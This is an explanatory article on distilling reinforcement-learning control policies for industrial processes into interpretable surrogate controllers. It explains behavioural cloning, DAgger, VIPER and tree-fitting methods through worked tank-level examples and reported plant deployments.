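# Distilling reinforcement-learning policies into interpretable surrogate controllers

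## What a surrogate controller is and what it can be used for

A surrogate controller is a short, readable control rule that an engineer fits to the behaviour of a neural network. The network has learned by trial and error, often in a simulator, how to set the valves, pumps or heaters of some process. A network of this kind, which turns plant measurements into control actions, is a neural policy. It may run the process well, but its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can check it by reading them. The surrogate reproduces the network's actions, more or less closely, in a form that an engineer can read: a decision tree, a formula, a weighted sum of measurements, or a rule built like the controllers that the plant already has. Practitioners call the fitting distillation. (The word has nothing to do with distillation columns, although one of those turns up below.)

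### Feedback control and the PID controller

A feedback controller compares a measurement with a desired value, the setpoint, and acts on the difference, the error. For example, a controller might regulate the water level in a tank by adjusting a valve on the outlet. The valve is the actuator, the device through which the controller acts on the process. If the setpoint is 200 cm and the sensor reads 210 cm, the error is 10 cm, so the controller opens the valve further. The level falls, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the measurements on which the next action depends. If the controller opens the valve too far, the level falls below the setpoint, and the controller must then correct the new error.

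The usual controller for such a job is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Its output is a sum of three terms in the error $e$, added here to a resting position $u_0$:

$$u = u_0 + k_P\,e + k_I \int e\,dt + k_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the current error. The second responds to the error accumulated over time, which removes a small offset that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the three gains $k_P$, $k_I$ and $k_D$, and can predict roughly what changing each one will do.

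This structure dominates industry. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a survey, published by Desborough and Miller in 2002, of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. In that survey, 97% of the regulatory controllers, which hold a measurement at its setpoint, had a PID structure. The figure is old, and what plants had installed is not quite the same as what their engineers would accept, but it does show what kind of rule plant staff have spent their working lives tuning.

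Hein and colleagues also list the limits of PID controllers, which are linear, do not plan ahead, and treat both sides of the setpoint alike. A PID controller that opens the tank's valve by 20 points when the level is 10 cm too high will close it by 20 points when the level is 10 cm too low, even if an overflow would be much worse than a low level.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids these limits by searching for a control rule instead of tuning a fixed one. The state is the set of measurements at one moment, and the action is what the controller does in response. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The return is the total reward over a run, and a policy is any rule that assigns actions to states. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

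The cart-pole, a standard test problem that Hein and colleagues use, gives these terms exact values. A cart on a track has to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of four numbers (the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and velocity), and the action is a force between −10 and +10 newtons, chosen afresh every 0.025 seconds. The reward is 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the cart near the middle, −1 once the pole has tipped too far or the cart has left its permitted stretch of track, and −0.1 otherwise. The return discounts later rewards:

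$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

with $\gamma = 0.97$ over 100 steps. By the author's own arithmetic, a reward about 23 steps ahead, a little over half a second, counts half as much as an immediate one.

The Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. When the tank's level is close to its setpoint, opening the valve to 55% instead of 50% hardly changes $Q$, but it may change $Q$ a lot when the water is near the brim. Some distillation methods use these differences to decide which of the policy's actions are most important for the surrogate to match.

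A policy can be a lookup table if there are few states. For large or continuous problems, researchers generally use a neural network, as Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and the policy is then no longer readable.

### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented case is a column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, coverage sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa, reports what ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said about the project at a Yokogawa users' conference in 2026. The two companies trained a controller on a simulator of the plant.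 For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, before the companies connected it to the valves. It then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The companies announced its formal adoption the next year, and Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% saving in steam. Sakura says it has been in routine operation for more than four years.

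The 40% saving is relative to manual control, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a readable automatic rule could have captured, although both companies say that PID and more elaborate conventional control had failed on these valves. The name of Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests that it uses kernel methods, which compute an output from similarities between states. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a close relative that uses a kernel approximation. The column's learned controller is therefore hard to read but may not be a neural policy. This makes little difference for distillation, since fitting a surrogate needs only states and their corresponding actions. The same algorithm controls acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Yokogawa (2025);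 Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that the implementation was still under detailed evaluation.

Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000, has a more modest system. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that software from an Edmonton start-up adjusts the chemicals and filter washing at the town's drinking-water plant, within ranges that the operators set. According to the developer's description, RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the learned controller changes the setpoints for coagulant, the chemical that makes fine particles clump together, rather than operating the dosing equipment directly. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. The system's current status is less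 clear than at Yokkaichi. Alberta Municipalities describes a pilot in the past tense, while an RL Core release for a June 2026 trade conference describes the company's product as deployed across municipal, wastewater and industrial facilities.

Google's data centres are an older precedent that certainly involved neural networks. In 2018 DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced that a learned system was controlling the cooling directly. Cooling Post reported that every five minutes the networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picked the best combination that met its safety constraints.

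### Why plants want a controller they can read

Hein and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, argue that nobody can test an industrial controller on every input it might receive, so nobody can list in advance every bad output it might produce. Reading the controller's rule can help people catch some of the failures that testing misses. They also claim, plausibly but without measuring it, that plant experts are more likely to deploy a learned controller they can understand and assess.

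Experience at Yokkaichi supports this in part. Control Global reports that when the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, the engineers sent it back for more training. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how, during the 35-day run, operators called a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The operators did come to accept it, and neither account mentions a readable copy of the controller. They seem to have been persuaded by months of supervised use, rule-based limits on the controller's actions, active alarms and interlocks, and a way to switch back to conventional control. A plant can evidently come to rely on a controller that its staff cannot read. The case for a surrogate must therefore be that it adds something to these safeguards or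 shortens the period of supervised use.

### What distillation produces

Write $\pi$ for the neural policy and $f$ for the surrogate. The engineer collects states $s_1, \dots, s_N$, notes the action $\pi(s_i)$ that the neural policy takes in each, and picks from a class $F$ of readable rules the one that comes closest:

$$\min_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(s_i),\,\pi(s_i)\big)$$

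Here $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement, such as the squared difference between two valve openings. The class $F$ might be all decision trees with at most eight leaves. A small class keeps the result readable but limits how well it can match the network.

The table gives one example of each of the four forms, all for the outlet valve of the tank. The numbers are the author's own. The opening $u$ is in per cent, and the error $e$ is the level minus the setpoint in centimetres, so a positive error means too much water. The last column is for a moment when the level is 10 cm too high and rising by 1 cm a minute, the accumulated error is 20 cm-minutes, and the inflow is 2 litres a minute above normal.

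| Form | Rule for the valve | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 70 if $e > 5$; 30 if $e < -5$; otherwise 50 | 70% |
| Formula | $u = 50 + 2e + 0.002e^3$ | 72% |
| Linear law | $u = 50 + 2e + 0.5q$, where $q$ is the extra inflow | 71% |
| PID-like structure | $u = 50 + 2e + 0.1\int e\,dt + 3\,de/dt$ | 75% |

Anyone can check these openings by hand and find the faults in both controllers. The tree makes the valve opening jump by 20 percentage points when the error crosses 5 cm. The linear law gives an opening of 110% when the level is 30 cm too high and the inflow is normal, so it needs an added rule for what happens at the valve's limit.

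Researchers have used the four forms unevenly. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 34 works that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy, of which 17 use decision trees and only two use equations. He counts another 54 that train a readable policy directly, with no neural policy to imitate. Hein and colleagues use "surrogate model" differently, to mean a learned model of the plant rather than of a policy.

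### Replacing the neural policy, or explaining it

Saulières defines a surrogate as an interpretable substitute for the opaque policy, used to understand the agent's behaviour. This definition combines two uses that are better kept separate. A replacement surrogate runs the plant, and the neural policy is no longer used after the surrogate has been fitted. An explanatory surrogate appears on a screen or in a manual while the neural policy continues to run the plant.

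A replacement surrogate should perform nearly as well as the neural policy, or better. If $J$ is a controller's expected return in closed loop, the engineer wants $J(\pi) - J(f)$ to be small or negative, where $\pi$ is the neural policy and $f$ is the surrogate. For an explanatory surrogate, the main criterion is fidelity, which is how closely its actions match those of the neural policy on a stated set of states. Here, those should be the states that the plant visits under the neural policy.

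A surrogate can be a good replacement for a neural policy but a poor explanation of it. In the tank example, suppose that the neural policy flicks the valve between 45% and 55% at every step when the level is at its setpoint, and that the surrogate simply holds the valve at 50%. As a replacement, the surrogate is probably an improvement, since the level hardly changes and the valve wears more slowly. As an explanation, it is wrong because it leaves out the flicking, which an operator standing next to the valve would ask about. Similarly, if a neural policy wastes chemicals, a surrogate meant to replace it should drop the waste, while one meant to explain it has to show the waste.

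The two uses also differ in how errors cause harm. A replacement surrogate's errors affect the process directly and change the states it has to handle next, so a small error can grow. An explanatory surrogate doesn't control the process, but its errors can mislead people into switching off a controller that works properly or leaving a faulty one running because the explanation looked sensible. Any guarantee an engineer gets by checking the surrogate holds for the plant only if the surrogate runs the plant.

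An explanatory surrogate also has to be replaced whenever a new version of the policy is introduced. At Yokkaichi, a new version of the controller took over in April 2022, and the staff were building another when Yokogawa interviewed them. Until someone fitted a surrogate to the new version, the operators would be reading about a controller that was no longer running the column.

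## Collecting the data and choosing what to imitate

An engineer collecting data for a surrogate can easily get the neural policy's actions, since the network returns one for any state within milliseconds. Choosing the states is harder. A surrogate fitted to the wrong states can match the neural policy almost everywhere and still run the plant badly.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest procedure is behavioural cloning, in which the neural policy runs the process, a log records every state and action, and the surrogate is fitted to that log like any other prediction model. For the tank, the log might hold readings of the level, inflow and valve opening taken every minute for a day.

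The log contains only states that the neural policy's own actions led to. A competent policy keeps the level near 200 cm, so the log may have thousands of rows between 195 and 205 cm and none at 230 cm. If the surrogate opens the valve slightly too little whenever the inflow rises, the level might climb to 208 cm, where the log has few rows and the surrogate's output is less reliable. A second error there could push the level to 215 cm. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the surrogate reaches.

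Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the damage can get. Let a run last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the surrogate $f$ disagrees with the neural policy $\pi$ in a state that the neural policy visits. Write $C$ for the expected total cost of a run, which is the return with its sign reversed. (The papers call this cost $J$, the letter used above for the return.) Then

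$$C(f) \le C(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the surrogate has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, which may number nearly $T$. Suppose a valve moves once a minute for a day, so that $T = 1{,}440$, and the surrogate differs from the policy once in 10,000 decisions. If each mistake led to only one bad minute, the expected loss would be 0.14 minutes a day. The bound allows 207 minutes ($1{,}440^2 / 10{,}000$). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this rate of growth, so a better proof could not remove the square for cloning in general.

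The effect also appeared in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that the kart can fall off. The learned controller was a linear law that computed the steering from the colours in a shrunken screen image, and a human player supplied the demonstrations. Extra demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were much alike and contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. A similar failure occurred in Super Mario Bros. The teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned controller had no examples of being right against an obstacle and often got stuck there.

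Cloning can work well when the task tolerates mistakes. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) cloned a neural policy that scored 200 on cart-pole into trees of at most 31 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The trees averaged 190.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth in the 2010 result depends on how one fits the clone. If the fit minimises the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone assigns to the logged action, the performance gap between clone and teacher grows only linearly with $T$ for a deterministic teacher and a clone that uses the same rule at every step. However, the main proofs assume that the class of candidate rules contains the teacher. That is reasonable when one network imitates another, but a tree with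 eight leaves cannot reproduce a network with thousands of weights. Some error will therefore remain however long the log is, and it will affect the surrogate when it runs in closed loop.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as with valve and heater settings. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the closed-loop error can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$. This can happen even if the process is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two processes that cannot be told apart from the log, each with its own teacher. Any smooth rule that imitates the teacher well enough will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a process, a cloned network did worse than no control.

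The theorem concerns specially built worst cases and smooth rules, such as a linear law or a smooth formula. It assumes that whoever fits the rule doesn't know how the process responds. It doesn't cover a tree with a constant action in each leaf, because the tree's output jumps, but that doesn't guarantee the tree will do better. An engineer with a good simulator does know how the process responds and can use that knowledge to collect better data.

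### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to shift control gradually from the teacher to the learned policy during training. Ross and colleagues then introduced a simpler method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the terms used here, it works as follows.

1. Run the neural policy, log its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and log the states that it reaches.
3. For each of these states, record the action that the neural policy would have taken.
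4. Add the new rows to all the earlier ones and refit the surrogate to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In the tank example, the second round would add the missing rows at 208 and 215 cm, with the wider openings that the neural policy uses there. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 rows. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track, although the controller was still a linear law.

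The first few surrogates may perform so badly that they collect useless data. DAgger can therefore let the teacher choose some of the actions during collection, with a probability that shrinks each round. In the Mario game, halving this probability each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. The gain is small, and Ross and colleagues suggest it came from having fewer rows in which Mario was stuck in the same place.

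The bound for DAgger is

$$C(f) \le C(\pi) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the average loss, an upper bound on the disagreement rate, of the best single surrogate over the states from all the rounds. The factor $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the neural policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the neural policy can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows linearly with $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the square is back.

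An engineer should test whether the neural policy can recover from unusual states. A half-fitted surrogate may push the process into states that were rare in the network's training, where the network's own action may be poor, and DAgger will copy that action as if it were correct. One check is to start the simulator in the states the surrogate reached, let the neural policy take over, and see whether the process returns to normal.

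### VIPER

DAgger gives every disagreement equal weight, which can waste a tree's limited leaves on states where the choice of action hardly matters. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which uses the Q-function to focus the tree on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. Bastani et al. wanted small trees because software can check them for safety. VIPER takes as input a simulator, the neural policy $\pi$, its Q-function, the number of runs per round $M$, and the number of rounds $N$. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the neural policy chooses every action.

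1. Start with an empty data set $D$, and let the neural policy serve as the first controller, $f_0$.
2. In round $i$, roll out the current controller $f_{i-1}$ for $M$ runs and log the states it visits.
3. Label each state $s$ with the neural policy's action, $\pi(s)$.
4. Add the labelled states to $D$.
5. Draw a new sample $D'$ from $D$, choosing each row with a probability proportional to $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
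6. Fit a decision tree $f_i$ to $D'$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever of the trees $f_1, \dots, f_N$ does best in validation.

The weight $w(s)$ is the return at stake in a state, calculated as the neural policy's expected return $V$ minus the return that would follow from the worst possible action. In an invented example, $D$ holds 10,000 tank readings near the setpoint, where $V = -2.0$ and the worst action gives $-2.1$, and 20 readings near the brim, where $V = -5$ and the worst action gives $-55$. The weights are 0.1 and 50, so each group has a total weight of 1,000. After resampling, copies of the 20 readings near the brim therefore make up about half of $D'$.

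Many reinforcement-learning methods train a network that outputs a probability for each action but no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The formula comes from a model in which an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$. Under the same model, Li and colleagues write $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This makes $V(s)$ zero, so the weight is minus the logarithm of the smallest action probability. A state gets a weight of 4.6 if its least likely action has a probability of 0.01, and 1.6 if that probability is 0.2. The weight therefore measures how unlikely the network is to take that action. It reflects how much return the action would lose only as far as the model holds, and a network can give one action nearly all the probability in a state where the choice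 barely affects the return.

### What the bound for VIPER covers

The theory starts from a different loss,

$$\ell(s,f) = V(s) - Q(s, f(s))$$

This is the return lost by taking the surrogate's action once and then handing control back to the neural policy. Added up over the states that the surrogate visits in a run, these losses equal, in expectation, the whole difference in return between the two controllers. The loss is zero when the two agree, and it can never exceed $w(s)$ when they don't, so counting each disagreement with weight $w(s)$ gives an upper limit on what the surrogate loses. From this, Bastani and colleagues derive

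$$C(f) \le C(\pi) + T\varepsilon + O(1)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The factor $u$ has gone, but $\varepsilon$ no longer means the same thing. It is now the average weighted loss of the best surrogate over the states from all the rounds, so it includes the cost of the mistakes. It is small if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, even if it is often wrong elsewhere.

Bastani and colleagues prove the guarantee only for Q-DAgger, which minimises a convex loss. A decision tree's loss is not convex, so VIPER's tree fitting is a heuristic without a proof. The theorem also needs a number of rounds proportional to $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss. For a run of 200 steps in which a mistake can lose 200 points, this is 1.6 billion rounds by this report's calculation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The Pong experiment described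 below used 80 rounds. The bound is useful mainly because it identifies the quantity that the engineer should make small.

### High agreement with a low return

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the point with a corridor of states numbered from $-k$ to $k$. A run starts in the middle and may last $T = 3(k+1)$ steps. Taking the action "down" one step before the left-hand end leads to a reward of $T$. The right-hand end gives a reward of $T - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the left-hand end gives nothing. The teacher is the best policy, which walks left and takes "down" one step before the end. It would turn back even from far along the right-hand side, because there is still time to reach the larger reward.

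With $k = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the rewards are 300 and 299.5. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but it misses the turn and earns 0. A student that always goes right agrees with the teacher only in the last of 100 states, but it earns 299.5. Choosing the student with the higher agreement would therefore lose the entire return.

The example justifies the loss $\ell$ better than it justifies the weight $w$ that VIPER uses in practice. In the corridor, taking an unavailable action ends the run with no reward. "Down" is unavailable in nearly every state, so the worst action there is worth 0 and the weight is 300 almost everywhere. By this report's calculation from these definitions, the weighted disagreement over the states each student visits is 300 for the student that always goes left and 29,700 for the one that always goes right,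 so the weights favour the wrong student. If the minimum covers only the available actions, the totals become 300 and 0.5, and the order is correct. For a plant, this suggests that the minimum should cover only actions a controller might plausibly take. If it includes slamming the valve shut, many ordinary states may look critical.

VIPER still treats all wrong actions in a state as equally bad. At the turn in the corridor, stepping left forfeits all the reward and stepping right wastes only a little time, but VIPER gives both mistakes a weight of 300.

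### Tree sizes in Atari Pong

VIPER's best-known result comes from the Atari game Pong. Bastani and colleagues gave the trees seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, and used a network with a perfect score of 21 as the teacher. For each method, they then looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
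| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

These figures date from 2018 and come from one game, but they show how much the choice of loss can matter when the teacher and the form of the surrogate stay the same. They also show that gaining the last point took a much larger tree, with 769 nodes instead of 127. An engineer could work through 127 nodes in an afternoon but is unlikely to read all 769. Tree size also varied widely across tasks. Three nodes were enough for a perfect score on a version of the cart-pole with only two possible forces. On a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

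Three years later, Li and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a size of 80 and still reached 21 points. When they left out the surrogate's rollouts and applied VIPER's resampling only to states the teacher had visited, the tree averaged −7.6, so the resampling weights alone were evidently not enough in this game.

### Working from the neural policy's logs alone

Sometimes the engineer has the logs and the network, but no way to run the surrogate. Li and colleagues designed Dpic for this case. It assigns each action in each state a penalty of $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ and grows the tree to minimise the total penalty of the actions it picks. In the corridor, the fatal wrong step would get a larger penalty than the harmless one.

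Used alone, the cost-based method works badly for small trees, the size engineers most want. On the cart-pole, with at most three nodes, the cost-based tree scored 17.8 and a plain clone scored 175.7. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty for every disagreement, which raised the three-node tree's score to 175.7 and the seven-node tree's to 194.0, compared with 167.8 for the seven-node clone. Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, some version of their method came first in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, they chose the size of the penalty by looking at the returns, so part of the lead may be due to tuning.

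In Pong, Dpic's trees scored about as well as VIPER's and stayed much closer to the states that the teacher visits, with a statistical distance of 0.09 compared with VIPER's 0.34. Li and colleagues argue that the states VIPER adds can distort the tree, since the teacher may never encounter some of them. A surrogate that will replace the teacher still needs those states in its training data to learn to recover from its own errors. For a surrogate meant to explain the teacher, the teacher's logs are enough, because branches for states it never reaches only make the tree longer.

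An engineer can also inject noise, adding a small random disturbance to the neural policy's action before it reaches the valve and logging the undisturbed action as the label. The tank's level then wanders over a wider range, and the log shows how the neural policy brings it back. Simchowitz and colleagues provide some theoretical support by proving that plain cloning limits the growth of errors if the teacher is smooth and stabilises the process, and if its data are spread widely enough. Noise is one way to get that spread, but a crude one, because random disturbances push the level up and down equally often, while a surrogate that always opens the valve too little pushes it in one direction for hours.

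### All visited states or a selection

A log may contain hundreds of thousands of rows, so one option is to fit the surrogate to a few informative ones. SILVER (Peilang Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs according to how much each contributes. It picks states near the boundary between two actions and fits a linear rule to them. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) object in *ReShap* that SILVER infers the action at these points from their geometry, so a label may differ from what the policy would do, and that the procedure only works with two actions. ReShap runs the neural policy for 1,000 episodes and fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to every state visited, with the policy's actions as labels. It uses Shapley values only to describe which inputs matter.

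This wider applicability is a stronger argument for using all the states than the results are. In the one direct comparison, on the cart-pole, linear rules from the two methods performed about equally well. In the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, ReShap's trees achieved 98.9% of one network's return and 102.7% of another's.

A data set can be uninformative even when it includes every visited state. One of the networks for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 logged states, so the tree fitted to this data was a single leaf. A month-long log from a steadily running plant could have much the same defect.

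ReShap is still behavioural cloning, since the surrogate never acts during data collection. As is common with behavioural cloning, a surrogate that agrees with the network more often can still earn a lower return. In a simulated moon landing, a tree agreed with one network in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one.

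### Labelling in a simulator

DAgger and VIPER both require the surrogate to act while it still performs poorly. In the racing game, the kart fell off the track as a result, and the program put it back. An overflowing tank or a flooded column can't be reset this way, and no plant manager would let a tree control the valves after only two rounds of training.

The rollouts therefore belong in a simulator, where the surrogate can control the process without physical risk while the network labels the states the surrogate reaches. A simulator often exists already, because many neural policies learn in simulation before they control a plant, as the controller at Yokkaichi did. The engineer can also start runs from rare conditions, such as a blocked outlet or a sudden surge in the inflow, that might not appear in years of plant logs.

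The simulator introduces a distribution shift of its own. If the real valve sticks and the simulated one doesn't, the training set will have no rows for the states that follow. Plant data can reveal part of this gap. While the neural policy or the operators run the plant, the surrogate can compute an action for each real reading without sending it to the valve. The engineer can then add to the training set any readings on which the surrogate and the neural policy disagree. This is safe, but it only covers states reached under someone else's control, so the engineer won't know which states the surrogate would reach on the real plant until it controls the valve.

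## Fitting decision trees and rules

Once the states and actions are in a table, software can fit a decision tree to them. Each split in the tree is a yes-or-no test that compares a measurement with a threshold, such as "error > 5 cm". The answer leads to another split or to a leaf, which holds an action. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a reader can follow how the tree reaches a decision.

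### Growing a tree from the data

The software starts with all the rows in one leaf. It tries every measurement and every useful threshold, keeps the split that makes the actions on each side most alike, and repeats the search on each side. It stops splitting a leaf when all its rows have the same action, or when another split would exceed a limit on the tree's depth or number of leaves.

For numerical actions such as valve positions, the result is a regression tree, and each leaf outputs the average action of its rows. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual criterion, which is to choose the measurement $j$ and threshold $v$ that minimise

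$$G(j,v)=\frac{n_L}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_L+\frac{n_R}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_R$$

Here $n_L$ is the number of rows, out of $n$, in which measurement $j$ is at most $v$, and $\mathrm{Var}_L$ is the variance of the actions in those rows. $n_R$ and $\mathrm{Var}_R$ are the corresponding count and variance for the remaining rows.

Suppose the tank's log has four rows, with errors of −8, −4, 4 and 8 cm and valve openings of 30, 38, 62 and 70%. (The tank and pump calculations in this section are the author's own.) The variance of the openings is 272. Splitting at 0 reduces $G$ to 16, with leaves at 34% and 66%, while splitting at −6 reduces it only to 139. The software therefore splits at 0, and two more splits reproduce all four rows exactly. It never revises the first split, even if a different one would have led to a smaller tree.

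A regression tree with eight leaves can put the valve in only eight positions. If the neural policy follows $u = 50 + 2e$ between 10% and 90%, eight leaves give errors of up to 5 percentage points, and reducing them to 1 point takes 40 leaves. The jumps between positions can also keep the process oscillating.

The number of leaves grows quickly when a controller has many inputs and outputs. The half-cheetah, the simulated running robot in the previous section, has 17 measurements and six joint torques to set. The VIPER tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted to it in 2018 kept 96% of the network's return, but its 9,757 nodes included 4,879 leaves with six torques each. Nobody could read a tree that large, although software could still check it.

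### Why a diagonal boundary needs many splits

Much of this growth comes from the shape of the splits. Suppose the tank has a pump that is either on or off, and that the neural policy turns it on when

$$e + 10r > 0$$

where $e$ is the error, between −10 and 10 cm, and $r$ is the rate at which the level rises, between −1 and 1 cm a minute. The pump then starts early when the level is rising fast. On a graph with $e$ across and $r$ up, the boundary between on and off is a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right.

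An axis-aligned split tests one measurement, so its boundary on this graph is a horizontal or vertical line. A tree of these splits has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The best tree with four leaves tests whether $e$ is above 0. If it is, the pump runs when $r > -0.5$, and otherwise it runs when $r > 0.5$. The tree is wrong in the small triangles between the steps and the diagonal. For example, if the level is 3 cm too high and falling by 0.4 cm a minute, the neural policy turns the pump off, because $3 - 4 = -1$, but the tree leaves it on.

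With $n$ leaves, the triangles cover at least $1/(2n)$ of the graph, which is 12.5% for four leaves and 1% for 50. Reaching 0.1% takes 500 leaves. The errors lie beside the switching line, where a well-regulated tank spends much of its time. Halving the error takes twice as many leaves if the boundary depends on two measurements, and about four times as many if it depends on three.

### Engineered inputs and oblique splits

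One remedy is to add a column to the data for $z = e + 10r$. A single test, $z > 0$, then reproduces the policy exactly. Plant staff will recognise $z$ as the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. The engineer has to know which combination to add, but a rough guess is useful. With $e + 8r$, one test is wrong on 5% of the graph, and a tree without the extra column needs ten leaves to do as well. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues included the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) in the inputs, none of which can be seen in a single screen image.

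The alternative is to let the software search for the combination. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of measurements, $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots \le b$, so its boundary can lie at any angle. This makes the search harder, since there are infinitely many angles to try, and the tree harder to read. An operator can see at a glance whether the level is above 205 cm, but a weighted sum of a level, a flow and a temperature has to be calculated, and its units have no physical meaning.

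### Linear leaves and ORCAID

A leaf can also hold a linear law instead of a fixed action. One linear leaf reproduces $u = 50 + 2e$ exactly, while a tree with constant leaves needs 40 leaves to come within one point of it. Linear leaves also allow the use of standard control theory. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree with one test and two linear leaves to a conventional optimal controller for cart-pole. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they verified in 3.9 seconds that the pole would settle upright from any start within 0.03 of the target in each measurement. Vos and Verwer object that linear leaves are harder to interpret, because the reader must understand several formulas instead of a few actions.

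*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique splits with linear leaves and is meant for continuous actions.

1. Run the neural policy and group the visited states into clusters. Sample new states around the cluster centres with a little noise, and record the policy's action in each. This prevents thousands of nearly identical rows from dominating the fit.
2. Draw many candidate splits through randomly chosen data points. For each candidate, fit a linear law on either side and add up the squared errors. Refine the best candidate with an evolutionary search.
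3. Repeat on each side until the linear laws fit well enough. Then drop any measurement whose removal barely increases the error.
4. Merge neighbouring regions if a single linear law fits both nearly as well, and simplify the conditions that define them.
5. Run the surrogate as in DAgger, add the states where its actions differ greatly from the policy's, and refit.

On the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules were enough to match the network's return. The drawback is that each rule can be complicated. For a simulated swimmer, one tree has a single split, but that split uses a weighted sum of five measurements, and one of the torque formulas below it uses seven.

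Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with plain regression trees and with Cubist, an older method that attaches linear formulas to rules with axis-aligned conditions. Every method used a DAgger loop. The table shows each method's return as a percentage of the neural policy's, averaged over nine runs, with model size in brackets.

| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
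| Lunar lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
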